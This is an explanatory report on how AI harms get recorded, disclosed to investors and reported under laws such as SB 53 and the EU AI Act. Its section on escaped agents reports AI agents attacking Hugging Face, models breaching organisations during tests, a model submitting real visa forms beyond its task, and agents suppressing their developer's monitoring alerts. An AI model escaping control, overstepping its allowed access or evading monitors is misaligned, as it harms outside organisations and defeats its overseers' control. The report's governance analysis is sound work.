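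The OECD's total is larger partly because its monitor groups only articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit reported months after a death can count as a second incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. Human editors catch more of these problems, but they depend on what a few people choose to send them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that one prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database stopped looking for articles about an incident when they found nothing new or ran out of time.

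All three databases therefore consist mostly of incidents that journalists have already reported, and the AI Incident Database relies almost entirely on English-language reporting.

### How a harm drops out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Any filter could exclude harm from the credit-scoring model in their earlier example, which is used in a country without an English-language press. The table compares this harm with a fatal robotaxi crash in an American city. The percentages are invented, and each assumes that the harm has passed the earlier filters.

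| Filter | What has to happen in the credit case | Credit model | Robotaxi crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that the lender refuses these residents unusually often | 30% | 99% |
| Attribution | They identify the model as the cause, rather than the applicants' incomes | 40% | 95% |
| Recording | Somebody documents the pattern, and the document survives | 50% | 99% |
| Reporting | The document reaches a person willing to publish it | 10% | 95% |
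| Capture | A contributor or news service picks up the article | 30% | 90% |
| Scope | The article fits the database's definition of an incident | 90% | 99% |
| All six | | 0.16% | 79% |

The crash will probably reach the database, while the credit model has about a 1 in 600 chance of doing so. Fixing a single filter makes little difference. Even if the database picked up every relevant article in every language, the credit model's chance would rise to only about 1 in 200.

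Existing records tend to miss slow harms at nearly every stage of reporting. A car crash happens at a known time and place, and police and insurers write reports about it whether or not anyone suspects the software. But a harmful credit model causes no single event that would prompt anyone to open a file.

Even when the database records a diffuse harm, it may understate the harm's scale. If a journalist exposed the credit model after it had refused 10,000 families, the database might list this as one incident, just as it does for a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre.

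### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Gaps in the record make trends harder to spot when the share of harm recorded changes from year to year. The number of entries in a database depends on how often people use a system, how often each use causes harm, and how much of that harm the database records. Suppose people use a tax-advice chatbot 10 million times in a year, it makes 100 harmful errors, and 10 of these reach a database. The count could double the next year because people used the chatbot twice as often, because its rate of harmful errors doubled, or because the database recorded 20% of the errors instead of 10%.

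| What happened | Uses | Harmful errors per million uses | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| More use | 20 million | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| More danger | 10 million | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| Much more use of a safer chatbot | 40 million | 5 | 10% | 20 |

To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know the exposure, the number of times the harm could have occurred. Outsiders can estimate exposure fairly well for only a few AI systems, including driverless cars. American regulators require companies to report crashes, and those involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

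Outsiders cannot see how much most AI systems are used. Developers have detailed logs of how people use their products, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) observe in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that independent researchers rarely get access to them. Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, or in deepfake scams, which use AI-generated imitations of real people.

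### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots failed American users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a harm if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or did not discourage it. They used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many such harms each entry described. Their estimate was two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

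Nearly all of the increase from 2024 to 2025 came from two entries that each summarised a wider problem, not from chatbots becoming thousands of times more dangerous. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. Of the twelve entries in 2025, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests that had drawn out harmful answers, and three were summaries. One of the two summaries behind the increase concerns a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other concerns an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Mengesha and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two. The OpenAI statement is also a poor measure of harm caused by chatbots, since a user can show signs of suicidal thinking and still get a helpful answer.

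If the count included only entries about individuals, it would rise from two to six. The OECD monitor's unfiltered count was similarly misleading. Eight of its entries matched in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

To estimate the true numbers, they again relied on OpenAI, which had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that percentage to all chatbots in both years, which gave about 4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's published test results for several models to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Assuming that other chatbots failed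 at the same rates, they calculated that there were about 2.4 million failed conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On these estimates, the database captured fewer than one in a million of the failures in 2024. The number of failures rose by about two-thirds the next year, but the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend, with medium confidence, as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each exposure does less harm on average. When they simulated errors of up to about a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, "mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. The remaining 9.8% went to "escalating", in which harm per exposure is growing and exposure is not falling.

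An error in the 0.15% figure would change the number of failures and the number of conversations by the same proportion, so the share that went badly would stay the same. That share depends entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models, and other companies may not have improved as much. If their chatbots handled 40% of the conversations in 2025 and still failed 60% of the time, the overall share would be about 44%, still lower than in 2024. A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real conversations. OpenAI chose challenging ones, so real failures may have been much rarer than these estimates suggest.

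OpenAI's openness also made the record look worse. Its statement helped push the count for 2025 above 10,000, while Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026, so there were none to add to the total. A developer that noticed this would have another reason to withhold its figures, but without such figures nobody could have estimated the trend. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that for harms this private or diffuse, researchers need surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

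### What developers say after an incident

A database could still help with enforcement if publishing incidents pushed developers to explain themselves. Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have labelled reports that contain a response from the organisation that built or used the system. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and found 163 reports with this label, covering 48 of the incidents. Only five of these reports were official statements that a company volunteered. The others described the reactions of victims, politicians and other outsiders, or quoted comments that a journalist or regulator obtained from the company.

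Those comments often blamed someone else. When journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that people wrote the articles. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said customers could adjust the program themselves.

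The official statements were not very informative either. Microsoft published one about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and Google published one about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

Incidents did not seem to get more responses when it was known who was responsible. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 with a labelled response. This difference could be chance, since it means about 16 incidents where 22 would be expected. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or used the system made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from the public rather than from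 a developer.

In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, a 14-year-old victim lobbied lawmakers in Washington, and the state promised new legislation. People can therefore respond strongly to a harm they can't trace to a developer, as long as there are victims they can recognise. But in deepfake cases like this one, lawmakers focused almost entirely on punishing whoever made the images, and gave little attention to the social media companies whose services helped to hide them.

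Companies may respond more seriously when their AI systems harm organisations than when they harm individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused users, but it opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative, and two incidents at one company cannot establish it.

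### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have to describe their material risks, whether or not a journalist has written about them. A risk is material only if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. A harm that falls on other people and never costs the company much may not be material. Some European rules use a broader standard, double materiality, which also covers a company's effects on other people.

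In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about harmful AI content, and it repeated the warning in its next annual filing. Alphabet did not mention a risk like the one that affected the Turkish sites in either filing.

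Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company had filed both before and after the incident, and the researchers checked whether either filing mentioned the type of risk involved.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
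| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

A company could count as disclosing a risk without mentioning the incident. In April 2026, for example, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. In its next filing, Meta added AI agents to its general security warnings but did not mention the takeovers. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

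A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the reading. It assigned each incident and each relevant passage to one of 24 types of risk, and had to quote the text that supported each label. Human coders labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages for comparison. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

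A further check covered 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed both before and after. Two language models each rated the company's warning as describing the harm in 89 of them. This supports the study's count, although both models came from Anthropic and might make the same mistakes. Nearly half of the matches relied on very general warnings, such as Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed", so the finding that companies disclosed half of these risks rests on a lenient standard of disclosure.

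### Do companies disclose what victims can make them pay for?

The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because specific victims can make a company pay.

They ruled out some simpler explanations. A company that lists many risks will anticipate some incidents by luck, so they shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year. By luck alone, companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms in advance. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap also appears within individual companies. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed 66% of its system failures in advance and none of its social system harms.

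The wording of the filings also suggests that companies are thinking of their own losses. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or unreliable AI systems, the warnings named only the company as a victim.

However, the size of the gap depends on how closely a warning must match the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated their analysis with looser matching standards.

| What counts as a match | System failures not disclosed | Social system harms not disclosed |
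|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 broad categories | 33% | 58% |
| A warning about any AI harm | 20% | 33% |

They prefer the strictest standard because the broad categories combine very different harms. Under those categories, a warning that a chatbot might make mistakes would count as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. That is a good reason, but they seem to have treated vague warnings inconsistently. They counted Microsoft's sentence about flawed algorithms as disclosing a risk of unreliable systems, but did not count Alphabet's warning that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society" as disclosing any of the 24 risks. Companies probably do say less about social harms, but the 98% figure may exaggerate the difference.

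Having particular victims does not seem to be enough to get a harm disclosed. Only 63 of the 169 social system harms fell on society as a whole. The other 106 had narrower victims, like the Turkish news sites, yet the filings omitted nearly all of these harms. The news sites could presumably measure their lost traffic, but they may have had no legal claim, or their losses may have been too small to matter to Alphabet's investors.

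People who lose their savings to a deepfake advertisement usually find out that they were defrauded, but the filings omitted 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these, a third party misused the AI system, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. This suggests that whether the filings include a harm depends more on the company's liability than on whether the victims can be identified.

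Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed AI risks even when their own systems hurt people. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon did not mention any harm from AI in its filings before or after the accident. Perhaps the cost was trivial for a company of Amazon's size. Amazon may also have covered such accidents in a general warning, which Allmendinger and colleagues would have missed because they examined only passages that explicitly mentioned AI.

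Uncertainty about causes could also explain why social system harms are missing. A company's lawyers might leave out damage to public debate because nobody can show that its AI caused any, rather than because nobody could sue. The study cannot separate these explanations because the same harms tend to be both widely shared and hard to trace. Examining harms that are widely shared but easy to trace, such as the $3 overcharge, would help. If companies omitted those too, the lack of a motivated claimant would be the better explanation.

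News coverage probably doesn't account for the gap. Journalists tend to report the most conspicuous social harms, which are also the most likely to embarrass a company. If filings omit even these, they probably omit obscure ones too. But the way incidents are reported limits what the study can show about untraceable harms. In 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use of AI, no company was named as being behind the system, so there were no filings to check.

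The timing of disclosures suggests that most companies added warnings about AI risks because everyone was talking about AI, rather than because their own AI had harmed people. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. The share of incidents that companies failed to disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But disclosure of social system harms barely changed, with companies failing to disclose 99% of them before 2024 and 96% afterwards.

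The evidence fits the view that companies disclose what they expect investors to worry about. A victim with a good legal claim can make a harm expensive enough for a company to disclose, but so can a regulator, a fall in sales or a change in investors' views of AI. Linking the incidents to later fines, lawsuits and share prices would show how much each of these matters.

The study did not cover some of the most important developers because they were private and did not file with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, and Anthropic was also among the most frequently named. If Anthropic goes ahead with its planned share sale, its filings may show whether it warns investors about harms that fall mainly on other people.

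## Does mandatory incident reporting bring hidden harms to light?

A law can make AI developers report incidents that are neither newsworthy enough for journalists to cover nor financially risky enough for companies to disclose to investors. California and New York have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. But each of these rules has a threshold, and most diffuse harms fall below it.

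### What developers have to report

The two American laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
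- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, copies these definitions.

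Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and Article 73 requires the same of providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

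| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028, in effect |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
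| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |

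Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", for which a voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Article 73 applies from the same dates as the high-risk rules it depends on. The EU postponed those rules in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

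The American penalties are small, and in both states they apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer must report but faces no penalty under these laws if it doesn't. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company California could fine. An amendment cut New York's maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Under the EU's rule, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million.

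The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to avoid the deadline by putting off a conclusion, but the deadline still doesn't start if the developer never learns those facts.

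### Which diffuse harms fall below the thresholds?

The table applies the laws to diffuse harms from earlier examples. It assumes a frontier model caused each harm, which favors the American laws because many credit and diagnostic programs are much smaller than frontier models.

| Harm | Reportable in California or New York? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A $3 overcharge on 10 million bills | No, because the loss is $30 million | Probably not, unless officials add the losses together |
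| A credit model that penalises certain postcodes | No, because nobody is injured and no property is damaged | Yes from December 2027, if it breaks discrimination law |
| An exercise app that causes 500 injuries | No, because these are 500 separate events | Possibly, as serious harm to health |
| A diagnostic program that misses 500 serious illnesses | No, for the same reason | Probably already, under the EU's separate medical device rules, if it counts as a medical device |
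| A town's loss of trust in local news | No | Almost certainly not |

To reach $1 billion at $3 per person, the billing agent would have to overcharge more than 333 million people, nearly the entire US population. Even then, the developer could argue that these were millions of small incidents rather than a single large one. The exercise app injures ten times as many people as the law's threshold for a catastrophe, but one at a time and only by giving bad advice.

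The words "a single incident" therefore exclude most diffuse harms. The legislature presumably intended this, since its findings concentrate on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But Sidhu and colleagues say the whole field has yet to work out how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments.

The EU's definition is broader because its part on fundamental rights sets no minimum level of damage. Unlawful discrimination by a lender's model against one family could qualify. However, the provider can't report discrimination it doesn't know about, and no single credit refusal reveals the pattern.

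All of these laws also depend on regulators being able to reach a developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto of a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread, using publicly available AI models running on local machines. A criminal who released such a worm would not report it, and the models' developers might never learn of it. Matias and Zhang want an independent reporting system that doesn't depend on frontier developers.

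### The escaped agents of 2026

In 2026 several AI models got out of their test environments and interfered with real organisations. These harms were concentrated and soon discovered. Most had a known victim and left computer logs, so a reporting law that missed them would probably do worse with a harm spread over millions of people.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public heard | Who disclosed it |
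|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | By October | October | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's internal agents suppress monitoring alerts | Before October | By early October | Early October | OpenAI |

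OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates of the Hugging Face attack, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the dates of the three breaches. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it instead.

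In the first three cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within about a day of working it out, so a 15-day deadline would have made no difference. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Anthropic's breaches went undisclosed for about three months. Matias and Zhang write that developers found similar incidents soon after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests they could have found them earlier if they had looked.

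California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The only remaining category is deception. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, but a lawyer could argue that they did so without deceiving anyone, or that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

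The agents that suppressed alerts fit the fourth category much better, because they interfered with their own developer's monitoring. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on how much they raised the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI makes that judgement first. Because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but according to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies they had breached. GovAI concludes that current reporting laws have important gaps.

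The developers told the public about every incident in the table, which a defender of voluntary disclosure could cite in its favor. But they may have done so because they were being watched closely by then. After July, reporters, rivals and officials were all looking for more escapes, so a developer that kept quiet was much more likely to be exposed than in the spring. Disclosure also seems to have remained partial. According to Xinhua's account of the California lawsuit, the complaint says OpenAI had told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, at most a third of the more than 80 it admitted to investigators.

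The state learned that number through an investigation backed by subpoenas, not through SB 53. It also sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which do not require a minimum number of deaths. OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of November, the court had not ruled on any of this.

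### Plans to widen the duty

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose changes to California's AI safety laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he asked how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the recent ones.

The panel's recommendations, released on 18 November, call for wider incident reporting, independent testing and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the official summary (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). None of this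 is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Federal officials have mostly relied on requests. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for doing so. Three federal agencies published incident practices the next day, but Hoefer notes that these are voluntary. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

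A lower threshold for loss of control would have covered Hugging Face and probably many of the incidents that OpenAI did not publish. It would do little for the overcharged customers or the families refused credit, because the systems that harm them are doing roughly what somebody set them up to do, and so nobody has lost control of them.

### When does it pay to report?

Even if the law covered a diffuse breach, the developer would still have to decide whether to obey. In the earlier example, a developer that conceals the breach has a 6% chance of a sanction. Suppose the breach carries a fine of *F* and concealing it adds a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for failing to report. A developer that reports then pays *F* for certain, while one that conceals expects to pay 0.06 × (*F* + $1 million). The table compares this with the conspicuous breach, where the chance of a sanction was 68.4%.

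| Fine for the breach (*F*) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealing, diffuse breach | Expected cost of concealing, conspicuous breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $63,000 | $718,200 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $90,000 | $1,026,000 |
| $10 million | $10 million | $660,000 | $7,524,000 |

If the fine for a breach is $50,000, both developers report. At $500,000, the developer with the diffuse breach does not report, and at $10 million neither does. A higher fine deters breaches, but it also makes a developer that has already committed one less willing to report it.

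A higher fine for concealment, by contrast, encourages reporting. If *F* is $500,000, the developer with the diffuse breach will report once the extra fine exceeds about $7.8 million, nearly eight times what California allows.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a cheaper solution in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The state can charge a firm that reports its own breach slightly less than the firm would expect to pay if it concealed the breach. With a fine of $10 million, a developer that conceals a diffuse breach expects to pay $660,000, so the state could charge $650,000 to any developer that comes forward. Developers would then expect to pay less by reporting, but a firm deciding whether to commit the breach would still face almost the same expected penalty.

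Suppose there are 100 such breaches. Without the discount, the state would catch about six developers and collect $11 million from each, or $66 million in all, and the rest of the breaches would stay hidden. With the discount, all 100 developers report and pay $65 million between them, and officials don't have to investigate. Kaplow and Shavell add that risk-averse firms are also better off, because they trade a small chance of a ruinous fine for the certainty of a moderate one.

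This looks like a very good bargain, but avoiding the breach would still have cost the developer $5 million, far more than $650,000. To make compliance the cheaper option, the state would need to raise the total fine for a concealed breach above $83 million and charge just over $5 million for a reported one. The public might also object to a discount of more than 90% for a company that had harmed millions of people.

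The state also needs to know the chance of catching a firm that conceals an incident. If officials believe that chance is 20% when it is really 6%, they will set the reduced fine at about $2.2 million and receive no reports. If they underestimate it, they will get reports but weaken deterrence.

Kaplow and Shavell's basic argument also applies to firms that know what they have done. A developer that hasn't noticed its model's bias can't report it, and having to report any bias it finds might discourage it from checking. Lower penalties for reporting therefore work best alongside a duty to monitor.

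Fines may not be the largest cost of reporting. In the earlier example of a leaking customer-service agent, publishing the incident cost the developer $6 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If discovery of a concealed incident would cost the same $6 million, the fines above bring the total to $17 million, and a developer that conceals the incident expects to lose 6% of that, or about $1 million. It would stay quiet even if the state forgave the entire fine for reporting. With the fine forgiven, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $84 million to make public disclosure cheaper.

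Confidential reporting avoids most of that $6 million, which is a good argument for California's decision to keep individual reports secret. But SB 53 doesn't reduce the penalty for developers that report their own violations. A developer whose report shows it broke its own published safety framework could face a separate penalty of up to $1 million, and the act doesn't stop the Attorney General from using the report as evidence.

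Competition between firms could also encourage reports. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has given automatic amnesty to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, if no investigation has started. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller found that cartel discoveries rose around the time of this change and later fell below their old level, which is consistent with the policy first exposing cartels and then deterring new ones. Harmful AI products often involve several firms too. In the hospital chatbot example, the model's supplier, the chatbot's developer and the hospital might each know something about the fault, and under a similar policy each would have a reason to report it first.

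### What pilots report

Aviation is the usual example of a reporting system that works. In December 1974 a TWA crew flying into Washington misunderstood an approach instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

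The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, it did not involve a crime or an accident, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

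Three of its features would be easy to copy: the body that collects reports is separate from the one that punishes, people who report get something in return, and the system accepts reports of near misses. SB 53 separates collection from punishment to a limited extent, since reports go to the Office of Emergency Services rather than the Attorney General, but the office can pass them on to other agencies. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI. Such a system would collect events like the 20 visa applications, which the State Department never processed.

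But pilots have reasons to report that AI developers lack. A pilot is on the plane, so unsafe procedures threaten her own life. The other pilot or an air traffic controller may also have seen her mistake, and if either reports it, she gains little by staying silent. When a developer finds that its model gives slightly worse advice to one group of users, its staff are in no danger and there may be no other witness. It is also hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same decades.

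### Telling the victims

Data breach laws require companies to inform people whose personal data has been stolen. Copying people's records leaves no trace that they can see, so the harm stays hidden from them until the company notifies them. California's law took effect in 2003, and every American state now has such a law.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared identity theft in states with and without these laws, adjusting for other differences. The comparison was possible because states adopted the laws in different years. The researchers estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

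The benefit is real but modest. Many people probably throw the letter away, and those who read it may not know what to do. The estimate also relies on thefts that consumers reported to the government, so if the letters made victims more likely to report, the true benefit was larger.

A similar law for AI could require a lender to write to everyone a faulty model had refused, or a company to tell 10 million customers about a $3 overcharge. This would make it almost certain that somebody notices the breach and, unlike a confidential report, would tell victims whom to blame. But a developer often has no list of the people its model has harmed. It may know which hospitals use its diagnostic program but not which patients went without a scan, so the hospitals would have to notify them. If the harm is a town's loss of trust in its newspapers, there are no particular individuals to notify.

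Requiring developers to write to victims also gives developers a strong reason not to look for harm, as explained above. One compromise is to keep early reports confidential and require letters only once the developer or the state has established that people suffered a loss. Victims would hear later than they do under the data laws, but developers would be less afraid to investigate.

### Adding up weak signals

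A developer's own monitoring will miss some harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that developers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects at all, which leaves detection to the people affected.

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 1960s. A patient with a rash and her doctor can't tell whether her tablets caused it, but both can report it to the regulator, whose staff look for patterns across hundreds of thousands of reports. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Simon Davis described one simple method in 2001, the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular problem with the share for all other drugs.

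The same calculation would work for AI. Suppose a public complaints line has received 400 reports about one exercise app, and 40 of them mention a torn tendon. Among 20,000 reports about other exercise apps, 400 mention a torn tendon. The ratio is

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (400 ÷ 20,000) = 10% ÷ 2% = 5

Evans and his colleagues treated a ratio of at least 2 as a possible warning if there were at least three cases and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 5 gives officials a reason to investigate whether the app tears tendons, though it does not prove that it does. Officials can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use the app, which outsiders seldom know.

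The method can also work when most harms go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Regulators have still discovered many dangerous side effects from the reactions that were reported. It is a bigger problem if people report some products or problems much more readily than others. If a newspaper runs a story about the exercise app, complaints about tendons will surge and the ratio will jump, even if the app hasn't changed.

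Pooled reports work best for injuries that are otherwise rare. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it, because a clinical trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so few doctors would have thought to blame a painkiller for one. A diffuse AI harm may look equally ordinary, since people are often turned down for jobs and mortgages, and most would never think to report the software. For these harms, officials need something closer to a trial, such as sending a lender pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode.

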